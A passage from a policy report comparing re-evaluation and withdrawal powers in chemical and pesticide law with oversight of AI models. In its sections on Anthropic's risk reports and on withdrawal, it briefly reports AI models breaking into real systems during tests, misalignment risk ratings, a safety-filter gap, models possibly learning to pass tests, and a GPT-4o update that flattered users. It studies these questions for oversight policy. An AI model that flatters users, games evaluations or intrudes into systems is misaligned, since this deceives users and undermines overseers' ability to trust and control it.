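Five days before that deadline, the EPA reported that it had completed draft risk assessments for 685 of the 726, or 94 percent, but these were still some way from decisions. At a later count, it had reached final or interim decisions in 582 cases and had yet to reach either in the other 144. It acknowledged that many of the final decisions were late. Congress moved the deadline to 1 October 2026.

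Missing the original deadline did not affect manufacturers, because a pesticide can stay on the market while its review is unfinished. Glyphosate, the best-known weedkiller, has been under review since 2009, and in September 2026 the EPA announced a partnership with the US health department to expand the evidence for that review. The agency can act on an urgent danger at any time, but only the review schedule requires it to examine products nobody is worried about.

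In the EU, approval of an active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest, lasts 10 to 15 years. The authorities then reassess the substance, according to *Food and Feed Safety Omnibus*, an analysis by the campaign group PAN Europe. In principle, delay hurts the company, which loses its market if the approval isn't renewed. But the Commission extends an approval when the authorities are late through no fault of the applicant, so a slow review then has much the same effect as in the United States.

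#### Should approvals expire at all?

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed approving many pesticide substances without an end date. The proposal was part of a package to simplify food and feed rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements* traces it to repeated requests from member states and interested parties for faster and clearer procedures.

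The Commission mainly argues that routine renewals take up expert time that should go to studying the substances most likely to cause harm. It expects to cut administrative costs by roughly 25 to 35 percent, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* (2026). Supporters also hope that safer alternatives would reach farmers sooner. The proposal excludes substances that regulators already want to replace with safer ones, according to Dupré and Kpenou's *European Commission confirms weakening of pesticide legislation* (2025). The final version also excludes substances whose risk assessments have uncertainties or missing data.

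Opponents reply that new science enters the system because approvals expire. PAN Europe warns that many pesticides could stay on sale without periodic reassessment, and cites a statement by 200 scientists against the package. Générations Futures, a PAN Europe member group, counted 49 synthetic pesticides that would gain unlimited approval if the rules took effect on 1 January 2027, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs raise alarm over 49 pesticides facing unlimited approval*.

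Regulators could still reopen an approval whenever they had cause, but the two sides disagree about where the cause would come from. A company that needs a renewal has to assemble up-to-date studies to keep its market. Without an expiry date, somebody else must notice a problem first, and often nobody outside the company has the money or motive to look. The Commission's case is good for substances with a long, well-studied record but weaker for others. A risk assessment with no known gaps in 2026 may turn out to have some by 2040.

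Member states have been working on a compromise. Agence Europe reports that it would limit first approvals to 15 years, as in the Commission's version, except for low-risk substances, which would have no limit. When ARC2020's *Simplification Sandwich* was published, the EU had adopted only the narrowest of the package's three proposals, on data protection for biocides, in May 2026.

### How late a periodic review comes

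Suppose a regulator reviews a product at fixed intervals, and a danger is equally likely to emerge at any time between reviews. If the regulator finds the danger at the next review, the delay ranges from zero to the full interval and averages half of it. The average delay is therefore 7.5 years for a 15-year cycle, six months for an annual cycle and three months for a six-month cycle.

This result assumes that every review detects any danger present. If a review catches the danger with probability q, and successive reviews are independent, the average delay rises to T(1/q − 1/2). With even odds of detection, the average delay is 22.5 years for the 15-year cycle and nine months for the six-month cycle. The review itself also takes time. If a danger was present from the first day but the original check missed it, as with many hidden capabilities of AI models, the first chance to discover it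 comes only after the full interval T.

Whether these delays are too long depends on how long a product stays in use. People have sprayed some pesticides for half a century, so a review every 15 years will at least reach them. Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. Those 22 months were too short for even one review on the pesticide schedule, but long enough for three at six-month intervals.

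Even a six-month interval is long compared with the pace of discovery. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a first review six months after the system card would fall in January 2027, long after customers had found the WordPress and PHP flaws. Scheduled reviews of hosted models are therefore mainly a backstop for slow changes and for problems that nobody has reported.

Open-weight models can stay in circulation for years after their developers have moved on, so a review schedule that runs for longer makes more sense for them. But after a few years the developer may have no interest in reviewing an old model, and whatever it finds, it cannot alter the copies people have already downloaded.

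### Reviews started by new evidence

The EU can review a pesticide's approval at any time if new scientific knowledge suggests that the substance no longer meets the criteria. One source of such knowledge is the reports that manufacturers must file about their own products.

REACH has a more elaborate version for industrial chemicals. A company must update its registration on its own initiative when it learns something new about a substance's risks, or when its volumes or uses change. The original wording required updates "without undue delay", which gave companies wide latitude on timing, and the Commission's 2018 review of REACH criticised them for failing to keep their registrations up to date. Since December 2020, they have had fixed deadlines of three to twelve months, depending on the kind of change.

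ECHA must also examine at least 20 percent of the registrations in each tonnage band to check that they contain the required data. In a separate procedure, a member state evaluates a substance that has raised suspicion and can demand tests beyond the standard list. The random element in ECHA's checks is worth copying for AI, because a provider has reason to take care over all its reports if any of them might be fully inspected.

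#### Deadlines under TSCA

The 2016 amendments to TSCA gave the EPA a timetable for existing chemicals. After designating a chemical as high priority, the agency must publish the scope of its evaluation within six months. It has three years, or three and a half with an extension, to decide whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must propose a rule within one year and issue a final rule within two.

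The EPA has been falling further behind, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). A court order required it to complete eleven evaluations in 2026. By the end of June it had completed one and published drafts for three more. It had no draft for the other seven, almost six years after settling their scope in August 2020. In December 2025 it had finished evaluations of 1,3-butadiene and five phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic.

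Newer evaluations have started slowly too. In December 2024 the EPA gave high priority to five chemicals, including vinyl chloride. Draft scopes were due within three months, but eighteen months later only vinyl chloride had one. The EPA has also postponed the deadline for companies to hand over existing safety studies on these chemicals until May 2027. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond thinks the EPA is unlikely to order new tests before it has read those studies, which would leave very little time before the evaluations are due.

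Finishing an evaluation does not in itself protect anybody. The EPA completed its evaluation of the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020 but did not propose a rule until August 2024, three years after the deadline. In mid-2026, it had yet to propose required rules for fourteen other chemicals.

Outsiders have at least been able to enforce the deadlines in court. The eleven evaluations are under a court timetable because community groups sued, and in April 2026 an asbestos campaign group went to court over a proposed rule due in December 2025. If the law had only required the EPA to review chemicals "periodically", these groups would have had weak cases.

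#### The whole chemical or selected uses

The EPA issued its first procedure for these evaluations in 2017. Its *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) replaced that version and changed, among other things, the required scope of an evaluation and the process for revisiting a completed one. In September 2025, the agency proposed a third version.

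Under the 2024 rule, the EPA evaluates a chemical as a whole, including all its uses. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, the proposal would let the agency leave out particular uses, as well as exposures that are unlikely to result in an unreasonable risk. At the end of June 2026, the agency expected to publish the final rule in July.

A practical argument for the change is that an agency that completes one evaluation out of eleven in half a year would benefit from having fewer things to evaluate. A quick decision about a dangerous household spray may also do more good than a complete study that arrives years late.

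However, small exposures add up. Suppose a worker breathes in a solvent at 40 percent of the level that would cause concern, drinks another 40 percent and absorbs a further 40 percent from products at home. Each exposure looks harmless, but an agency that dismissed them one at a time would miss that they total 120 percent. The agency would also have to decide which uses were unlikely to matter before studying them.

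The courts have not settled what an ordinary evaluation must cover. In May 2026 a federal appeals court sent back the EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the agency had not justified leaving out sewage sludge, recycled goods and some kinds of waste. But the court decided that case under a stricter provision for chemicals that persist and accumulate in living things.

A regulator that re-evaluated an AI model after a discovery would face the same choice. Testing only the ability that raised concern is quicker. However, gpt-oss was held back in hacking by weakness in general skills, such as managing time and using tools, that matter for many other tasks. If a new technique improved those skills, an evaluator who tested only hacking could miss increases in several other dangers.

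### What the EU's Code requires after release

The Code of Practice calls for re-evaluation on a schedule and at several triggers. The quicker tests that the provider runs at trigger points under Measure 1.2 are the closest equivalent to the EPA's production limits, but nothing requires the provider to withhold the model until it has the results.

Measure 7.2 includes a good requirement that has no close equivalent in chemical law. When a provider explains in its model report why the risks are acceptable, it must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being true. A useful condition would be that a customer has produced a complete attack on widely used software with the public version of the model. Kues's exploit would have met that condition, without any argument about whether his discovery was material. A condition such as "a significant change in the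 threat landscape" would be almost worthless, because the provider could always say that it had not happened yet.

Measure 3.5 requires providers to monitor their models after release to find out whether such conditions have occurred. They can collect reports from users, pay rewards for discoveries, and watch public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse. They must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe are exempt. The access is valuable because an evaluator who can only use the ordinary product may measure its refusals instead of its abilities. But the provider sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

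The schedule applies to each provider's most capable models. The provider must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or a more capable model will replace it within a month. The first exemption reduces paperwork, but it removes the fixed date where one would be most useful, which is when people have learned more about a model that has not changed. Notice rules are weakest in that case. The provider must still act on new evidence that its assessment was wrong, but only if it notices the evidence.

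Outsiders can also prompt a review. Article 90 of the AI Act lets a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model qualifies as a systemic-risk model but has not been classified as one. The panel must give the facts and its reasons, and it can ask the Commission to obtain information from the provider. The Office can then investigate, but it is not obliged to.

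This makes Article 90 the closest equivalent in AI law to the power to review a pesticide at any time. It does not require a change to the model or an accident, and a researcher with a finding like Kues's could take it to the panel. Article 90's value will depend on how much the experts can see, because the most worrying evidence is likely to be in the developers' laboratories.

#### Annual audits in Illinois

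From 2028, Illinois will require independent audits of whether a developer has complied with its own published framework, but not of whether a model has become more dangerous. If the developer commits in its framework to repeating the hacking tests every six months, an auditor can establish whether it did so. Nobody could establish that kind of compliance for many conditional pesticide registrations. If the framework is vague, however, the auditor will have little to check.

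The table compares these arrangements by what happens when a review is late.

| Arrangement | When the second look is due | If it is late |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA order with a production limit | When output reaches the limit | The company has to stop at the limit |
| US pesticide review | Every 15 years | The product stays on sale |
| EU pesticide approval, current law | Before the approval expires, after 10 to 15 years | The approval lapses, unless the Commission extends it |
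| TSCA risk evaluation | Three to three and a half years after it begins | The chemical stays on sale, but outsiders can sue |
| EU Code of Practice | Every six months for the most capable models, and at trigger points | The model stays available while the AI Office decides what to do |
| Illinois audit | Every year from 2028 | The model stays available |

None of the AI arrangements holds up the product during a review. This greatly benefits developers and customers who depend on a model, but something else has to create pressure to finish the review on time.

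### Outside reviews of Anthropic in 2026

The best evidence on how outside re-evaluation of AI might work comes from voluntary agreements. Anthropic publishes a long report on the risks from its models about twice a year and has invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to review parts of it.

Re-evaluation changed Anthropic's own conclusions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second report, notes that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a filter against dangerous chemical and biological requests had had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. A thorough check every six months would have found the gap within six months.

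METR was more critical. Earlier in the year, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's first report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

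An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited fails as soon as someone discovers that it can do more. A company relying on this argument therefore needs frequent capability tests far more than one whose safeguards would work even if the model were more capable.

METR had much better access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but this time found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. Outside review ought to bring out such disagreements, since a developer that sets its own threshold also decides when its models have crossed it.

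#### Stale by the time of publication

The August report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after that date and its review of automated research 113 days after that date. In between, METR (2026) had already assessed a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release.

If a danger had emerged at a random moment in the six months before July, three months would have passed on average before the report's cut-off date, and more than three further months before METR's opinion. The average delay would therefore have been over six months, about twice what the simple formula gives. Regulators who set a six-month cycle should count the time it takes to write and check the report as part of the delay, or require urgent findings to be reported separately.

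Regular review of a whole company still has an advantage over a check at each release, as METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues. In July, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally, so a check tied to market entry would not have covered it.

#### Access and redaction

METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. The company removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

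The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to that of employees. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require some redactions. In November OpenAI agreed broadly similar terms with METR and three other assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

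Preparing to give outsiders access can itself uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff found a fourth case, from January, in a batch the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

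However, deeper access has made the published reviews harder to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions affected them. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

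#### Is this a real check?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

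METR's published reviews partly answer the objection that it is too close to the companies it evaluates, because an evaluator anxious to please them would hardly have called a report "far from adequate". The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and they can call on the regulator's powers if they find something wrong, whereas METR can only publish its findings or leave.

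Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Stronger powers would not solve this problem. Good scores on published tests may show only that a model learned in training to do well on those tests. Cotra wants companies to reveal the underlying evidence so that many researchers can debate it, which conflicts with the secrecy that Anthropic considers necessary.

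Cotra's argument applies more to a model's intentions than to hacking, where an exploit either works or does not. Compulsory outside re-evaluation could therefore start with dangerous capabilities, for which evaluators already have tests that others can repeat.

### Who pays and who does the work

Regulators miss deadlines in chemical law largely because they lack money and staff, and both depend on politics. The EPA's authority to charge chemical companies fees under TSCA was due to end on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Beveridge & Diamond reported that the agency had already lost the chance to collect fees for five substances before that date, while congressional committees were considering cutting its budget. The law that lets the EPA charge for pesticide applications lasts a year longer.

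An agency can reduce even a bad backlog by completing more work than it receives. According to EPA (2025), its pesticide office had 12,962 overdue items outside the fee system in October 2024. Over the following year it received 4,523 new ones, completed 10,963 and brought the overdue total down to 8,140. But the agency's effort is limited and did not rise everywhere. In the same year it completed 135 reviews of new chemicals, down from 165 the year before, according to Bergeson & Campbell.

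The EU's AI Office will soon have a similar problem. If ten providers each sent it a document as long as Anthropic's every six months, it would receive 3,720 pages a year. A few people could read that much, but they could not tell whether the documents were accurate without running tests. For its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access to the model, as well as a questionnaire, an interview and the company's scores on 212 benchmarks. At that rate, one team would need 200 business days, or most of a year, to check all twenty documents.

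METR did that assessment under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. An evaluator that works without a fee doesn't have to please its customer, but donors then have to pay for a service that mainly benefits some of the world's richest companies. Illinois will have developers hire their own auditors. This brings in more money but creates a familiar conflict of interest, because an auditor who is too strict may not be hired again.

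A fee would avoid both difficulties. Developers would pay it for each frontier model they kept in service, and the regulator would choose the evaluators and pay them with the money collected. The EPA's experience suggests that the authority to collect the fee should not expire every few years, and that the fee should rise with the number of re-evaluations a model needs.

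## Restricting, suspending and withdrawing a product

If a re-evaluation confirms that a product is dangerous, the regulator has to decide which uses to stop and how quickly. Chemical laws offer powers that range from a limit on one use to an immediate halt to all sales. Under most of them, companies can keep selling while the regulator gathers evidence and makes its case.

For AI, much also depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

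### Four kinds of power

The mildest power is to limit particular uses. Once the EPA determines that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, section 6 of TSCA requires it to act "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk. Its options include banning a single use, capping the chemical's concentration in that use, and requiring warnings and records. It can also ban the chemical altogether and make manufacturers replace or buy back what they have sold.

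The EPA carries the burden of proof. When it chooses a restriction and sets the transition period, it must consider whether feasible alternatives will be available, according to *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026).

The EU's counterpart is a restriction under REACH, which can ban or limit the manufacture, sale or use of a substance that poses an unacceptable risk and requires action across the EU. Here too, the authorities must show that a restriction is justified. A member state or the European Chemicals Agency prepares a proposal, and two expert committees assess the risk and the economic effects before the Commission and the member states decide.

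REACH authorisation puts the burden on companies instead. It applies to substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. The EU sets a "sunset date", after which nobody may use the substance without permission. An applicant must show that it adequately controls the risk. If it can't, it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Each authorisation has a review date, and a company that wants to keep using the substance must make its case again at least 18 months before that date.

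A phase-out ends a product's sale over time. Under FIFRA, the EPA can cancel a pesticide's registration if ordinary use generally causes unreasonable harm, a test that takes the product's benefits into account. At the cancellation hearing, the EPA has to present evidence of the harm, but the manufacturer has to persuade the judge that the product should stay registered. The manufacturer can keep selling the product until the hearing ends.

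The EPA can suspend a product while the cancellation case is under way if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning that continued use during the case would probably cause unreasonable harm. The manufacturer normally gets a quick hearing first, but if there is no time for one, the EPA can suspend the product immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

| Power | Who must make the case | Time taken | Existing stocks |
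|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA section 6 rule | The EPA | Up to seven years, including the risk evaluation | The rule sets end dates and can require a buy-back |
| REACH restriction | The authorities | Often several years | The restriction can allow a transition period |
| REACH authorisation | The company | Use ends on the sunset date, unless the company has applied in time | Companies need permission to use them after that date |
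| FIFRA cancellation | Mainly the manufacturer, once the EPA has presented evidence | Months if nobody objects, possibly years if somebody does | The EPA can let people sell or use them |
| FIFRA emergency suspension | The EPA | Immediate | The order can stop their sale and use |

### Asbestos

In July 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA banned nearly all products containing asbestos. Companies challenged the rule, and in October 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

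The court accepted that asbestos was hazardous. But TSCA at the time required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The EPA had compared a total ban only with no further regulation, and the court said it should also have considered measures in between, such as warning labels or bans on some products. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) adds that the court wanted the EPA to examine whether the substitutes for asbestos were toxic.

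The court also objected to the cost. The EPA itself estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over thirteen years and cost $128 million to $227 million, or roughly $43 million to $76 million per life.

The ban survived only for uses that were not ongoing at the time. As with a significant new use rule, the EPA could stop a discontinued use from returning but could not end a current one.

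The ruling discouraged the EPA from using section 6 at all. Rothschild (2024) writes that, under the old law, the agency never again tried to ban a chemical already on the market. Marrapese and colleagues count one final, enforceable section 6 rule for an existing chemical in TSCA's first 40 years, and it covered the industrial chemicals known as PCBs.

#### The second ban

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore costs when judging a risk. Rothschild reports that excluding costs was the Democrats' top priority in the negotiations, because some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed cost-benefit analysis for the defeat of the asbestos ban.

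Asbestos was among the first ten chemicals that the EPA evaluated under the amended law. The agency found unreasonable risks in 2020 and proposed a ban in April 2022. In March 2023 it released more data on two industrial uses for comment, according to the EPA. It issued the final rule in March 2024.

The rule covers chrysotile, the only type of asbestos companies were still importing. It bans the remaining uses, including vehicle brakes, gaskets in chemical plants, and diaphragms some factories use to make chlorine.

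The chlorine plants were the hardest to deal with because water suppliers use chlorine as a disinfectant. Eight US plants still had asbestos diaphragms, although plants without asbestos already made two-thirds of the country's chlorine, according to EHS Today. The EPA banned asbestos imports for these eight plants immediately but gave them at least five years to convert. A company with several plants to convert can take up to twelve years. Sellers of replacement brakes had about six months.

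This is a sensible way to treat dependent users because it prevents anyone from becoming newly dependent on the product and gives existing users more time if switching is harder for them. But it also means that some workers will be near asbestos well into the 2030s.

#### How the ban survived

Industry groups said the new rule went too far, while a trade union and several health groups said it did not go far enough. In mid-2025 the court paused the case for six months so the EPA could reconsider the ban, according to National Law Review's *EPA’s 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused as Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance* (2025). The EPA dropped the reconsideration that July. According to ADAO (2026), a campaign group that took part in the case, a government lawyer argued at the June 2026 hearing that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical.

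On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge without answering that question, because no challenger had shown a right to bring the case (Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, explains why the challengers failed. The industry groups did not prove which companies had been their members when they filed. The union described thousands of exposed workers but named none of them, and the court found the health groups' evidence of increased risk too vague.

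The ban therefore stands as written, and it still does not cover other types of asbestos or the asbestos already in older buildings.

#### The solvent rule that did not survive

Two months earlier, other judges on the same court had ruled on the merits of a similar rule and thrown it out. That rule, issued by the EPA in 2024, restricted the solvent methylene chloride, banning 40 of 53 uses and setting exposure limits for the other 13 (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The limit over an eight-hour working day was 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under the existing workplace standard.

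*Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 the court cancelled both the rule and the finding of risk behind it. According to Jones, the EPA should have judged each use separately instead of the chemical as a whole. The EPA also lacked evidence for its assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. It can try again, but companies no longer have to follow the 2024 rule.

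In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson, Engler and Schmit (2026) stress that TSCA requires "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than most US agencies must meet. The asbestos ban might have fared better against some of these objections, since the EPA had assessed the risk of each asbestos use separately.

The 2016 amendments made bans possible again, but bans are still slow and easy to challenge in court. Bergeson and Engler report that by spring 2026 the EPA had issued five rules through the ordinary section 6 process, and that all five were being challenged in court. The agency planned to amend two of them by the middle of the year, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

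### DCPA

DCPA, sold as Dacthal, was a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. In January 2013 the EPA ordered its only manufacturer, AMVAC, to supply more than 20 studies for the product's routine review. One was to test whether DCPA affected the thyroid in fetuses as well as adults. This mattered because changes in a mother's thyroid hormones can impair her baby's brain development.

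AMVAC missed the January 2016 deadline for the thyroid study and continued to sell DCPA. The EPA can suspend a pesticide because data are missing, without proving any danger, but it did not announce that it intended to suspend DCPA until April 2022. AMVAC submitted the study four months later.

In an assessment published in May 2023, the EPA estimated that pregnant workers who handled DCPA could receive 4 to 20 times the exposure it considered safe for a fetus, in some cases even with protective equipment. Product labels generally kept workers out of treated fields for 12 hours, but the EPA found that some fields could remain unsafe for 25 days or more.

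AMVAC offered to change how people used the product, but the EPA decided that no practical change would make it safe enough. On 6 August 2024 the EPA announced its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years, which stopped all sales and use. AMVAC gave up its registrations, and the EPA cancelled them that October.

| Case | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | First ban, July 1989 | Court ruling, October 1991 | 2 years 3 months |
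| Asbestos | Court ruling | Amended law, June 2016 | 24 years 8 months |
| Asbestos | Amended law | Risk evaluation, December 2020 | 4 years 6 months |
| Asbestos | Risk evaluation | Proposed ban, April 2022 | 1 year 4 months |
| Asbestos | Proposed ban | Final ban, March 2024 | 1 year 11 months |
| DCPA | Order for studies, January 2013 | Deadline for the thyroid study, January 2016 | 3 years |
| DCPA | Deadline | Thyroid study submitted, August 2022 | 6 years 7 months |
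| DCPA | Study submitted | Risk assessment, May 2023 | 9 months |
| DCPA | Risk assessment | Emergency suspension, August 2024 | 1 year 3 months |

The longest delay in the DCPA case came before the EPA had the evidence it needed to use its emergency power. AMVAC could keep selling the product for more than six years after the deadline for submitting a required study, so it had little reason to hurry. If the law had automatically suspended the registration when the study was overdue, the EPA would probably have received the study much sooner.

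The EPA then took another two years to act on the study. An emergency power does not guarantee a fast response, because officials still have to analyse the evidence, discuss milder measures with the company and prepare a decision that will hold up in court.

### What the EU can order

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the sequence of powers the AI Office has over general-purpose models. The Office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, or if the scientific panel raises an alert, Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code.

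Under Article 93, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can tell a provider to comply with its duties under the Act. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also have the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls all of these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The article sets no separate test for withdrawal and requires only that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. The EPA lost its first asbestos case for failing to show much the same thing.

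If a provider proposes commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without issuing an order. Christoph notes that EU competition law has a similar procedure. Binding commitments could restrict a dangerous use much faster than a contested order, provided they were specific enough to check.

#### The provider's own duty to stop

The Code of Practice also requires signatories to act without waiting for an order. Under Measure 4.2, a provider may develop, offer or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the provider must take appropriate measures, which can include tighter safeguards, limits on use, withdrawal or recall, followed by a new assessment.

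This duty could work much faster than Article 93, because the provider already has the model and the evidence. Like REACH authorisation, it makes the company justify continued use. But under REACH the authorities decide whether the justification is good enough, whereas under Measure 4.2 the provider decides, using criteria it wrote.

#### The first months of enforcement

The best-documented use of these powers so far is the AI Office's information requests of August 2026, which are the mildest formal step available. No order to withdraw or recall a model was publicly known by early December.

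A slow start would fit the Commission's record with large online platforms. It began enforcing the Digital Services Act in 2023 and soon opened cases against X and other companies, but according to Christoph, none of these led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

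Providers of models that entered the market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, generally until 2 August 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini. The products that have had the least scrutiny are the last to come under the new rules, as were the chemicals already on sale in 1976.

According to the European Commission, the Office has set up new confidential channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models to report problems. These firms may be among the first to notice when a model does something its documentation ruled out.

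### Grok and the new EU prohibition

The clearest example of a restriction on AI after market entry involves Grok, an AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X started asking Grok to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress women or put them in revealing clothes, and some of the pictures were of children.

On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, who could still make such images. On 14 January X said it would block Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act.

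The AI Act did not then specifically ban systems that made such images. The Commission had already proposed a set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, a little over eleven months after the images began to spread.

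The prohibition works like a section 6 ban on a particular use. Grok and other general-purpose systems can stay on the market, and providers can keep offering image tools if they prevent the banned results. The AI Office will be the main enforcer for systems whose provider also built the underlying model and for those that are part of very large platforms. National authorities will handle other systems, probably including many small "nudify" apps.

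Eleven months is fast for legislation. It helped that a bill was already under way, that the harm was visible in the images, and that hardly anybody defended the use. A ban on searching software for security flaws would be much harder to agree on, because defenders search for them as well as attackers. Even in the case of the images, most of the early protection came from changes that X made in January under public pressure.

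### Powers in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 93. The state laws on frontier models rely on disclosure and fines, and no federal agency has a specific mandate to withdraw a model because of what it can do. Officials can still ask a developer to restrict a model, as when OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners at the government's request.

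Some agencies have narrower powers that could apply. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2023 it reached a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The ban covered only that use by Rite Aid, so other companies could keep using similar software.

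The Commerce Department can prohibit technology from certain foreign countries on national security grounds. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. New sales had to stop within a month and updates by the end of September, but people who already had the software could keep it. Antivirus software soon becomes much less useful without updates, whereas an AI model from a foreign developer would work just as well the day after such a ban.

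In the Grok case, California's attorney general ordered xAI in January 2026 to stop producing the images. The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers the images rather than the system that makes them, so a victim has to find and report each one.

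### What withdrawal achieves technically

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it in part. It can close an account, disconnect a tool such as a web browser, refuse requests on a topic or block access from a country. X first limited who could use Grok's image tools, and then what they could make. A provider can also restore an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, and began reversing it three days later.

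Partial limits can fail because a banned customer may open another account, and a filter may miss a dangerous request that a user has disguised. Switching off the whole model avoids these problems, but it does not undo what the model has already produced. An attacker who has used it to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw, and any smaller model that another developer has trained on its answers will continue to work.

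Open-weight models are almost impossible to recall in practice. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The developer of a downloaded model generally cannot do any of these. In March 2023 somebody leaked LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people continued to share them.

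A regulator can still make an open-weight model harder to obtain. It can tell hosting sites to remove the files, stop cloud companies from offering the model and prohibit businesses from using it. These steps would leave fewer casual users, but criminals who already had a copy would keep it after law-abiding companies lost theirs.

#### How long a removal would take

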